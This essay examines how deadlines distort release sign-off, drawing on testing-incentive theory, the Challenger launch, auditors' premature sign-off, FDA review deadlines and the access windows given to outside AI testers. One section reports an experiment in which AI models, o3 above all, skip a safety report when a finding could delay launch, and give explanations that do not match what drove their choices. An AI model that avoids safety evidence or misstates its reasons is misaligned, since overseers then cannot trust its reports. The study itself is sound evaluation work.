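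The harm from a release and the losses from delaying it are hard to know. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI releases, treats both as specific to each company and release and impossible to observe directly, so it tries a range of values. The developer also bears only part of the harm, so it can have reason to stop testing earlier than is best for society, even if nobody at the company is careless. If the harm to society equals 1,000 weeks of delay but the developer would suffer a tenth of it, the best stopping point is 14 weeks for society and four for the developer.

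### Work that nobody measures

So far we have treated a week of testing as a fixed amount of work, but testers divide their time among tasks, and a manager can measure some of these much more easily than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who cares about their total effort but not how it is divided among tasks. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker gives less attention to the rest. One example in the paper is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics fear will lead them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

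For a testing team, the launch date is the easiest thing to measure, followed by the number of finished question sets. It is much harder to measure how carefully somebody read a record, or whether anyone thought of the missing browser test. The theory therefore predicts that a tight date will first reduce careful reading and thinking, while the automated scores still arrive on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that in this situation an employer should weaken, and sometimes remove, the reward for the measured task. They also find that different people should do the tasks that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A developer could do this by giving the slow studies to people who have no stake in the launch date.

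### Reasons not to look

A developer has less reason to test if a finding would oblige it to build safeguards. Suppose, as before, that the developer's own loss from a harmful release equals 100 weeks of delay, but that finding the property now obliges it to build safeguards that add 30 weeks of delay. Finding the property then saves the developer 70 weeks rather than 100, so it does best to stop testing after two weeks instead of four. If its own loss were only 20 weeks, it would do better not to test at all, even if the tests were free and took no time.

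The incentive not to test depends on whether safeguards are required by default. If they are required unless tests clear the model, a developer that doesn't test has to apply them anyway, and testing could save it 30 weeks. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had this structure. But it also tempts developers to choose weak tests that the model will pass. OpenAI's requirement to run automated tests on every model removes the option of not testing, at least for the dangers those tests cover.

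People also avoid information without making such calculations. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants divided money and used uncertainty about the effects on others as an excuse for selfish choices. It also cites research that describes avoidance as a way to put off information that would impose obligations. These studies concern individuals, often with small stakes, whereas a company has auditors, regulators and staff who may insist on seeing the information.

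### When silence is believable

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why a developer with a bad result might have little choice but to publish it. Suppose that companies can omit results but can't falsify them, and that readers know every company has run the test. Companies with good results publish. Readers conclude that the others did worse, so those with middling results publish too. This continues until only the company with the worst result has nothing to gain from publishing. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) observed that most existing theories reached the same conclusion, as long as announcements were credible.

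Managers do withhold information, however. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered the explanation that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information to disclose.

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, a test always reveals which ones, and companies publish clean results and hide bad ones. If readers know that companies always finish the test, they can infer that any model without a published result is dangerous. Now suppose companies finish it only half the time. Out of 1,000 models, 500 have no result to report, and 50 of these are dangerous. Another 50 have a bad result that the company is hiding. So 100 of the 550 models without a published result are dangerous, or 18%. If companies finish the test one time in ten, the figure is 11%, barely above the 10% for all models.

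Early sign-off can therefore make reports less honest as well as tests less complete, because a missing result looks innocent when unfinished tests are common. It also hurts honest companies, since readers apply the 18% to a company that really did run out of time. To clear itself, that company would have to prove that it has no result, which is hard without a dated plan and a log of the tests it ran.

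The theory assumes that readers notice when a result is missing. Few would notice a missing novice study, so hiding its result is easier than the theory suggests. But employees sometimes reveal hidden results, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is illegal in California.

### Choosing when to stop

A developer that tests willingly and reports everything still decides when to ask for approval. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study an applicant who pays for the research and benefits from approval whether or not the product is good, and an evaluator who benefits only if it is good. Their main application is drug approval. They compare the outcome with the statistician Abraham Wald's solution for a single person who bears all the costs and receives all the benefits. That person keeps researching while the evidence lies between two limits, approves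 once it rises above the upper one and rejects once it falls below the lower one.

An applicant who can ask for approval only once stops gathering evidence as soon as there is enough to persuade the evaluator. With a 5% ceiling, the applicant asks after four weeks, at 4.4%, rather than continuing to eight weeks and 1.8%, however useful the extra evidence would be to other people.

If an evaluator can send an applicant back for more research, the standard for approval rises, but the applicant also gives up sooner after poor early results because approval is harder to reach. An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance therefore does best to set it somewhat lower than it otherwise would. When research is costly enough, society can even be better off letting the applicant decide when to submit the evidence.

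This last result supports leaving developers some discretion, but it applies less well to AI companies. The applicant in the theory still has to persuade somebody else, whereas a chief executive who signs off a release runs the company that wants it. Henry and Ottaviani count only the benefits and losses of the two parties, but a dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it.

In this theory, an applicant can win over a doubtful evaluator only by doing research. If approval is instead due on a set date regardless of the research, doing more can only put that approval at risk.

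Their results also hold if the applicant sees the evidence privately and can prove what it shows, provided the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. A system card that omits the dates and length of testing doesn't give readers that information.

### Rivals

Developers lose more by waiting when they have competitors. The developer that stops testing when the risk falls below 5% would stop at 10% if the threat of a rival launch doubled its weekly loss from delay, and it would gain nothing from even the first week of testing. The rival can do the same calculation. If each cuts four weeks of testing, they release in the same order as before, but with riskier models. Each might prefer to restore the four weeks, but only if the other does too.

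The strength of this pressure depends on how much a company gains by being first and how far ahead it already is. Gan's scenario draws on an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Four weeks of testing would use up a modest part of that lead. The argument is much stronger for two companies that plan to launch similar models in the same month.

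### Who had to prove what before the Challenger launch

When a deadline arrives before the evidence is complete, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. The space shuttle Challenger's launch is a well-documented example. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and they had no flight experience below 53°F. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would respond too slowly in the cold to hold back hot gas.

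The engineers' evidence was incomplete. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that he had been unable to quantify his concern. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the seals sprang back. Soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so the link between cold and leaking seals was open to dispute.

NASA's managers challenged the advice to wait. Thiokol's managers then met privately for about half an hour and came back recommending a launch. Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, had presented the original advice, but he changed his mind after a senior colleague told him to put on his "management hat". He testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol couldn't prove this, and the launch went ahead.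 Challenger broke apart soon afterwards, killing all seven people on board.

The data hardly changed during that half-hour. They were enough to stop a launch only if the default was to wait when in doubt, and that default changed to going ahead during a conversation the night before launch. Nobody had rewritten the rules, and the Commission found that NASA had formally followed its review procedure. The same thing could happen at a company whose policy doesn't cover late tests.

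The date was only one of the causes. The Rogers Commission traced the problem back to the original design of the joint, which NASA and Thiokol had come to treat as an acceptable flight risk. NASA's managers also had reasons for their scepticism. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch condition on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. This is also a single case that people studied because it ended in disaster, and commissions don't investigate launches that went ahead over similar doubts and landed safely.

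### The case for a gate with a deadline

The same conference call is also evidence for gates. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice but would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. If Thiokol had held to its refusal, the shuttle would probably have stayed on the ground. If approval had not been required, the engineers could only have sent a warning, which a busy manager might have put aside.

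A deadline can add to this leverage. A manager who needs a signature by Friday has a strong reason to find the staff and computing time that the testers requested a month earlier.

Deadlines also get work done sooner. A team without a date can always justify one more round of elicitation, and managers with urgent projects will borrow its staff. If the testers in the example get only half as much done without a date, they have a 10% chance of finding the property each week. Eight weeks without finding it then leave a risk of 4.6%, compared with 4.4% after four weeks of full effort. On these numbers, a four-week deadline gives slightly more safety in half the time. Testing under a deadline should be compared with the open-ended testing that a company would actually staff.

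Defenders of release approval can also point out that most of the bad incentives would exist without it. A developer would still have rivals, prefer not to find problems that are expensive to fix, and be tempted to hide bad results.

This is a good argument for having a gate and giving testers a deadline, but a poor one for releasing the model when they miss it. Testers keep both their urgency and their leverage if the release waits for them. If it goes ahead, they lose that leverage when they most need it, and the manager who left them short of staff still launches on time. A weak gate might even be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a theoretical model of a regulator, a maker of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it. In that model, a weak safety standard can make the product less safe than having no standard.

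Making the release wait also has a drawback. Testers who can hold up a launch don't bear the losses from the delay, so they may ask for more testing than the risk justifies. Henry and Ottaviani's evaluator similarly sets too high a standard because somebody else pays for the research. A company could limit this by requiring testers to say what result would change the decision, and by letting a senior person overrule them in writing.

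### What could be observed

Many of these predictions could be checked against a developer's own records. If developers stop testing as soon as they can persuade the person who signs, their final risk estimates should cluster just below the limit. If a tight deadline leads developers to cut work that nobody measures, most of the cancelled tests should be slow ones, and testers should read a smaller share of the test records when the schedule is short. If developers avoid expensive findings, they should test least where a finding would cost them most. They should also test more after a rule change makes safeguards the default. That comparison would be especially useful because it involves the same company before and after the change.

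Outsiders could also test some of the predictions. They could compare the length of access windows with the dates of rival launches. When results that a developer left out of a system card later become public, outsiders could check whether those results are worse than the published ones, as Dye's theory predicts.

Approvals would cluster just before a deadline whether the deadline made people finish their tests or give up on them, so a cluster alone would not show which had happened. Only the second explanation predicts that products approved in the rush will later turn out to have more problems than others. Researchers have made this comparison for drugs.

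## Experiments and field studies of sign-off under a deadline

The drug studies look at what went wrong after approval. Research on auditing covers an earlier stage, when people who are short of time record work as finished without doing it. Neither field closely resembles AI development, but both have decades of data on deadlines and sign-off, and nobody seems to have published anything comparable about AI developers.

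### Auditors who skip steps

Auditors check a company's accounts by working through a list of steps, such as asking customers to confirm what they owe. Whoever completes a step signs it off. *Incidence of “Premature Sign-off” on Audit Procedure* defines premature sign-off as signing off a required step without doing it or covering it by another procedure.

An executive who gives early sign-off may know exactly which tests are unfinished, but premature sign-off hides the unfinished work from the executive too. If a tester in the six-week example had ticked "records reviewed" after reading 400 of the 3,000 records, the head of research would have signed believing that all of them had been read.

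Most of the evidence comes from asking auditors what they do. Alderman and Deitrick did this in the United States in 1982, and others have since run similar surveys in Britain, New Zealand and Malaysia. In *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, Willett and Page wrote to people who had recently passed the exams for chartered accountants in England and Wales, and found an "appreciable incidence" of irregular practices similar to premature sign-off. Such surveys can show that the behaviour is fairly common among trained people, but they don't measure its exact rate well. Auditors who cut corners have a reason to deny it, and one questionnaire may count skimming a document while another counts only skipping a step entirely.

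These studies are more useful for showing which steps people skip. According to Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 60.5% of Willett and Page's respondents gave budget pressure as a reason for considering irregular methods, 41.1% said the work was unimportant, and 30.3% said it was boring. The budget is the number of hours the firm allows for a task. An auditor who thinks a step is pointless may be right, and the firm should then remove it. But some steps seem pointless only because they rarely find anything, such as reading the 401st record of a model's work after 400 clean ones.

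### How much pressure, and what reduces the practice

A somewhat tight time budget may do little harm. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), by Otley and Pierce, found that bad practice increased sharply as auditors saw their budgets as nearly unattainable. Whether a budget looked attainable depended partly on the fee the client expected to pay and on how much the senior auditors on the job took part. In a New Zealand survey cited by Arnold and colleagues, 50.4% of the reasons for tight budgets concerned fees and 26.8% concerned poor planning.

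In these results, the same person reports both the pressure and the misconduct. That is a weakness, because someone who skipped a step has a motive to remember the budget as impossible. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the pressure. In a 2004 experiment with Australian auditors, Coram, Ng and Woodliff varied the time budget and the risk that the accounts were wrong. Under a tighter budget, the auditors were more willing to accept doubtful evidence whatever the risk, but they cut a sample short mainly when the risk was low. So they seem to have saved time partly where they thought it was safe. That is reassuring if they could judge the risk correctly, which is harder with a new AI model than with a familiar type of company account.

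Accepting doubtful evidence is easy to overlook because the auditor still carries out the audit step. In *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type*, Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007) studied one form of this, accepting weak explanations from clients, alongside premature sign-off. An AI tester does much the same as those auditors by accepting an engineer's assurance that a strange result is only a bug in the test.

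The experiments and surveys have limits, and they don't all agree. Some American research with hypothetical cases found that tighter time budgets made accountants more likely to under-report their hours but no more likely to sign off prematurely. Accountants who under-report finish the work in unrecorded time, which protects this year's audit. But managers base next year's budget on the recorded hours, so the next team starts with too little time. AI testers who finish a four-week job in three by working weekends would mislead their employer in the same way about how long testing takes.

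Most of this research concerns time budgets rather than deadlines. An auditor can have plenty of budgeted hours left and still face a filing deadline on Friday. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison asked about the two pressures separately in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*. Senior auditors had felt deadline pressure more often than budget pressure over the previous year, and most found it more stressful. Staff auditors, who rank below them, felt the two about equally. These findings make deadlines a plausible cause of skipped work, but reports of stress don't show that auditors signed off on work they hadn't done.

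When time is short, a firm's supervisor can honestly allow more time, move time from another task, or approve a quicker procedure. Each of these leaves a record that can inform the next budget. *Underreporting and premature sign‐off in public accounting* (Shapeero, Chye Koh and Killough, 2003) found that supervisors and managers were less likely than seniors and staff to sign off prematurely. Experience may explain the difference, or firms may promote more careful people, or managers may have fewer dull steps to do.

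Review by a supervisor is less dependable than it looks. Hyatt and Taylor found in 2013 that supervisors were more likely to report a false sign-off when the staff member had been under *low* time pressure. Leniency toward a junior with an impossible budget is humane, but it means that when the schedule is tight, false sign-offs are less likely to reach the people who could change it.

### The drug-review clock

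The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Before 1992 it had no time limit, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA aims to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The target was six months for "priority" drugs and 12 months for standard ones, and the standard target fell to ten months in 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

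Average FDA drug review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Faster reviews are a large benefit to someone waiting for a cancer drug, and any harm from haste has to be weighed against that benefit.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of FDA approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the approval rate in each month of review among the drugs still waiting. Among priority drugs submitted under the new law, this rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of the sixth-month rate. Before the law, the approval rate in the sixth month had been low.

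The standard drugs give the best evidence that the deadline itself caused the bunching. Under the 12-month limit, approvals piled up in the twelfth month. When Congress changed the limit to ten months, the peak moved to the tenth. The new limit didn't make drugs easier to review, so the shift is hard to explain without the deadline.

A peak in approvals just before the deadline could be harmless if the deadline only made reviewers finish work they would otherwise have put off. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with all the others in a sample of 337 drugs from the years after 1992. They controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience.

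The deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had more frequent safety alerts. There was no clear difference in whether companies stopped selling some forms of the drug, which they often do for commercial reasons.

These ratios are imprecise. The published standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. Withdrawals are rare, so a few more or fewer would change that estimate a great deal.

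It is also unclear how the harm would come about. One possibility is a rushed label, because the FDA usually settles a drug's label, including its dose and warnings, at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey, FDA staff told government inspectors they worried about having too little time at this stage. Another is that the agency consulted fewer outsiders. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before a public committee of expert advisers. Carpenter and colleagues also found fewer committee meetings for drugs approved just before the deadline than for other drugs, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

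### The dispute over the data

The 2012 article followed one that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. The 2008 article reported later safety problems in 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

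Carpenter corrected the figures that summer. In KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admits leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but says the FDA missed many itself. He also published his raw data. The new rates were 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others.

Most of the gap remained after the correction, but it rested on few cases. About 13 of the 88 deadline drugs (15%) were labelled as having a safety problem, compared with about 11 of the 226 others (5%). If five of those 13 turned out to have no real safety problem and five of the other drugs turned out to have one, the rates would be about 9% and 7%. Changing ten labels could therefore remove most of the gap, though there is no reason to think that the remaining errors all ran in that direction.

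The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently. In Carpenter's figures, only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) fell near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". One likely reason is that a company can answer the FDA's objections and resubmit its drug, which starts a new review with a new deadline. A drug approved on the last day of its second review just meets the new deadline, though it missed the original one.

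Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then challenged the 2012 article in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounders, factors that could affect both the timing and the safety of a drug. After correcting for these, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had both signed the FDA's earlier letter, and Nardinelli was an economist at the agency, so they had a stake in the answer but were also well placed to know the records.

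Part of the link could arise without any haste. A drug that raises few questions may be approved early, while one with worrying data takes up all the time available, so the drugs approved near the deadline would be riskier to begin with. This can't be the whole explanation, because Carpenter's comparison group also includes drugs that ran past the deadline, and those should be the most troublesome of all. But nobody assigned drugs to review dates at random, and statistical controls can only adjust for recorded differences.

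There is strong evidence that the deadline shifted the timing of drug approvals, but suggestive evidence at best that it made the drugs less safe. It is a large overstatement to say either that the 2008 figures prove deadlines kill people or that the FDA refuted those figures.

### The December rush

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around dates that no law had set. In the United States, 15% of drug approvals came in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. The December share was 21% in a sample from the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but neither holiday had this effect in the other region.

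Formal rules can't easily explain this, because time limits for review differ from country to country and the FDA's accounting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials want to finish pending reviews before a break. In support of this, the FDA approved more drugs in December in years when it had approved relatively few in the months before.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The European estimate is fairly firm, but the American one, with full controls, is only just significant by a lenient standard. Reports of harm are also a crude measure, since a popular drug can collect more of them than a more dangerous drug that few people take. However, the American result held when Cohen and colleagues controlled for market size. They also found that the December drugs were no more novel than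 the rest.

One of their checks addresses, better than earlier research could, the worry that companies timed their most doubtful drugs for a December review. If they had, all drugs due in December should have looked worse, whenever the FDA approved them, but the extra reports were for the drugs it approved in December. This suggests that the problem lies in the decision rather than the application. It doesn't quite prove haste, because officials still choose which of the waiting drugs to finish before the holidays.

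Cohen and colleagues also estimate the number of deaths. They multiply 77 December drugs a year by 1,200 reports per drug and take 20% of the result, which gives about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, so the total comes to roughly 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise it to 9,000. The estimate assumes that rushed review caused every extra report and that the drug caused each reported death. They say they can't count the patients whom an earlier approval saved, so even a correct death toll wouldn't show that the rush did more harm than good.

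They explain that busy officials approve drugs instead of rejecting them because an approval is visible at once and counts as output. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. A company that launches AI models faces the same imbalance, and a launch also brings in revenue.

Cohen and colleagues suggest stopping the rush with a "holding tank," in which a drug approved just before a holiday would get one more review in January before going on sale. An AI company could easily do the same with a release approved the day before a product event, if it were willing to announce the model and ship it a week later.

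### Approval before the final trial

All these drugs had finished their main trials before the FDA began its review. Accelerated approval, which also dates from 1992, lets companies put off part of the testing. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict longer life or better health. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients really benefit.

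In September 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals it reviewed still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Those 35 are about a third of the approvals with unfinished trials but only an eighth of all the approvals reviewed. The count leaves out trials that finished late.

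Once a drug is approved, its maker has little to gain from finishing a trial of it quickly. A good result only lets the company keep selling the drug, and a bad one may force it off the market. Approval also makes it harder to recruit patients, because they can get the drug from their doctor without the risk of being assigned to the comparison group. A late trial is therefore not always a sign of bad faith.

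In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on their trials' progress every six months. In March 2024, the FDA declined for the time being to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was how far enrollment in its confirmatory trials had progressed.

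The rule still allows early approval, but the company has to start the slow work while it still needs that approval. In the six-week example, an equivalent rule would let the release go ahead without the novice study's results, but only if the study had recruited its participants and set a finishing date. The head of testing then couldn't have cancelled the study on 29 June without stopping the launch.

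### Four AI models decide whether to look

A developer might let an AI model stand in for the person who signs off, by assembling the evidence for a release or choosing which further checks to run. The release decision then depends partly on how readily the model looks for bad news. Omer Tafveez of the University of Michigan tested this readiness in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, published in September 2026, using GPT-5.5 and o3 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic.

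Each model plays a professional deciding whether to launch an AI system, such as an assistant that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It can inspect a safety report first or launch without reading it. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and calling off the launch earns nothing. The scenarios vary in how likely the report is to contain a problem, how bad the problem would be, how many points the model loses by inspecting the report, and whether the model is offered a named report or has to search through old records. Each model completes all 900 combinations five times.

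When the models could get a named report, Opus inspected it in 96% of runs and o3 in 48%. A second test used 50 selected scenarios to separate the effort of inspecting a report from the duty to fix any problems it revealed.

| Model | Main test, named report | Free to look, no duty | Looking costs 60 points, no duty | Free to look, must fix problems, may delay or cancel launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
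| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 48% | 100% | 18% | 40% |

In many of the 50 scenarios, the models had previously been reluctant to look, so only the differences between the last three columns are very informative.

Some of the skipping was reasonable under the game's scoring. Suppose that a problem always makes the launch fail and that the model cancels the launch if it finds one. If the chance of a problem is p, skipping the report earns 100 − 250p points on average. Inspecting it earns 100 − 100p, minus the points deducted for inspecting. Before that deduction, the report is therefore worth 150p points, which is 15 if the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 if it is 70%. A model that gives up 60 points to rule out a 10% risk lowers its average score, though the people the system might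 harm would probably want it to inspect the report anyway.

By the same arithmetic, the chance of a problem should strongly affect whether a model inspects, but raising it from 10% to 70% increased the four models' inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. The models' mistake is smaller than this figure suggests, because some scenarios involve only harmless problems, for which the chance shouldn't matter. Severity had a much larger effect. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the possible problem was negligible and in 89% when it was serious.

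In economic theory, a developer has a reason not to look for problems if finding one would oblige it to act. Only o3 clearly behaved this way. With free access, it inspected in 40% of runs when a finding might delay or cancel the launch. The figure was 86% when the instructions kept the duty to fix problems but didn't mention cancellation, so the threat to the launch was the main deterrent. When inspection was expensive, the duty instead raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to 55% and Opus's from 72% to 96%. Tafveez suggests that the duty may make inspection look like part of the procedure, though the experiment can't confirm this.

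Once the four models had found a serious problem, they usually made the right decision. In cases that called for stopping the launch, they stopped it 88% to 100% of the time. They were weaker on the middle option, launching after a partial fix. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus mostly gave reasons that named no concrete measure, such as a limit on users or an error rate that would trigger a withdrawal. Another AI model classified these responses, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to good, so the proportions are approximate. Human sign-off documents also commonly contain vague statements such as "we will monitor the situation".

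The models' explanations were also an unreliable guide to their choices. In selected borderline cases, replacing a vague search through records with a named report changed 48% to 80% of decisions from skipping to inspecting, but the models mentioned this change in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. By contrast, Sonnet nearly always mentioned a higher chance of a problem but changed its decision in only 30% of those cases. The reason a model records for a sign-off may therefore not be what determined its decision.

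The experiment has no deadline. It uses points to represent everything a model gives up by inspecting, and a model may treat a lost week differently from lost points. Every scenario also fits in one prompt and tells the model that it can inspect something, so the experiment can't show whether a model would notice that nobody had planned a test. A model may well behave differently when it doesn't suspect an exercise. The free condition still suggests a sensible design for partly automated gates, in which test results arrive without a person or model having to decide whether they are worth the trouble.

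### How a drug regulator differs from an AI company

The FDA depends on fees and likes to show Congress good numbers, but its reviewers gain nothing from sales of the drugs they approve, whereas a chief executive who signs off a model has a business to run. If deadlines can distort the decisions of an agency with no product to sell, they could plausibly distort a seller's decisions more. This argument suggests only the direction of the effect, and the ratios for drugs can't be applied to AI companies. Concern about lawsuits and reputation may also make a company more careful than a regulator in some cases.

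Another difference is that the FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting an application or returning it with questions, while a company can meet its launch date only by launching. The pressure in the drug studies is therefore milder than the pressure a date rule creates.

The FDA studies also cover a narrower part of the work. The FDA's clock starts when the main trials are over, so a deadline can cut into only the time for reading the results, getting advice and writing the label. The equivalents in AI testing are leaving records unread and rushing the wording of the system card. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether a deadline leads people to cancel a study. Accelerated approval is a closer comparison for that question. Auditing is closer to the daily work of testers, although auditors work for a separate firm and can lose their licence for a false signature.

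The user-fee law paid for more reviewers when it set the deadlines. An AI company may announce a launch date without giving its testers extra staff or other resources.

Drug approval dates, withdrawals and warning labels are public, so Carpenter and the FDA could go through the list drug by drug and find each other's mistakes. Outsiders would find this harder to do for AI models, because the company that made the release decision holds the records of which tests were planned, when they ran and many of the problems found later.

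## How long outside testers had and what they left undone

Outside testers offer the best public view of those records, because developers sometimes publish when a tester had the model and what the tester couldn't check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest list of access windows. miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and advises readers to check the original documents. Its entries on the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research for Claude Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card. In the table, an asterisk marks figures that come from this list or from Charnock and colleagues rather than directly from a card, and "not listed" means miclchen gives no details.

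| Model and release | Tester | Time with the model | Version tested | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days* | Not listed | Not listed |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days* | Earlier checkpoint | Not listed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | One week for most of the work* | Not listed | Not listed |
| o3, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks* | Not listed | "Only three weeks" of work |
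| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks* | First checkpoint four weeks before release | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | AI Security Institute, Apollo | A week or less* | Early checkpoint (Institute) | Short notice, rapid turnaround |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks* | First checkpoint on 4 November | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days* | Not listed | Not listed |
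| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Early checkpoint | Few scenarios; model may recognise tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Apollo | Not stated | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days* | Two checkpoints | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | AI Security Institute | Not stated | Early checkpoint | Few scenarios; partly artificial tests |
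| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Pre-release checkpoint | Needed more time, tests and information |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | AI Security Institute | About two days and a few hours by the time of its statement | Final safeguards against hacking | Interim results; testing still running |

GPT-5 came closest to the 20 working days that the European Code suggests. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, a span of 17 weekdays. METR had exactly 20 working days if its access continued until the day before release, but miclchen couldn't establish whether it did. For o3, OpenAI's card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. Both figures may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

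Testers may not work every day they have access to a model. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, but only six of those eight days were weekdays, and the period included the Easter weekend. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days of it attacking the model. Ten testers can do more in three days than one can in two weeks, but few entries give the number of testers.

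These figures show no clear trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with its successor. In July 2026, some testers complained of getting days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They may well be right about their own access, but the table can't confirm a general decline because it mixes different organisations, models and kinds of test.

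The list also leaves out every test whose length nobody published, so a developer that gives testers three days and publishes the figure looks worse than one that gives them a day and publishes nothing. Its only entry for Google DeepMind is from February 2024, when testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Brundage and colleagues note that the company frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Because of these gaps, the disclosed windows could be longer or shorter than is typical, but Brundage and colleagues report that access has only rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

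### What a longer window allows

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. These testers can try basic prompts, use shared collections of attacks and run public question sets, which gives a rough idea of what the model can do. A short testing period suits the developer because it fits the release schedule and takes up less staff time. It can also give customers and governments some confidence that the model is below a danger threshold.

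Testers with 20 working days or more can write tests for the specific model, fix those that break, and repeat runs to see how much the results vary. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it lacks the skill or because the tester's software gave it the wrong tools. A tester with three days may have to report the failure without finding out why it happened.

Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. This is reasonable for comparing windows but may be unrealistic for small organisations. If a team has to test another company's model in the second week, that week adds less than a full week of work on the first model. More staff or computing power could also make up for a short window in tests that split easily into separate runs, but would help less with designing a new test, where each step often depends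 on the result of the last.

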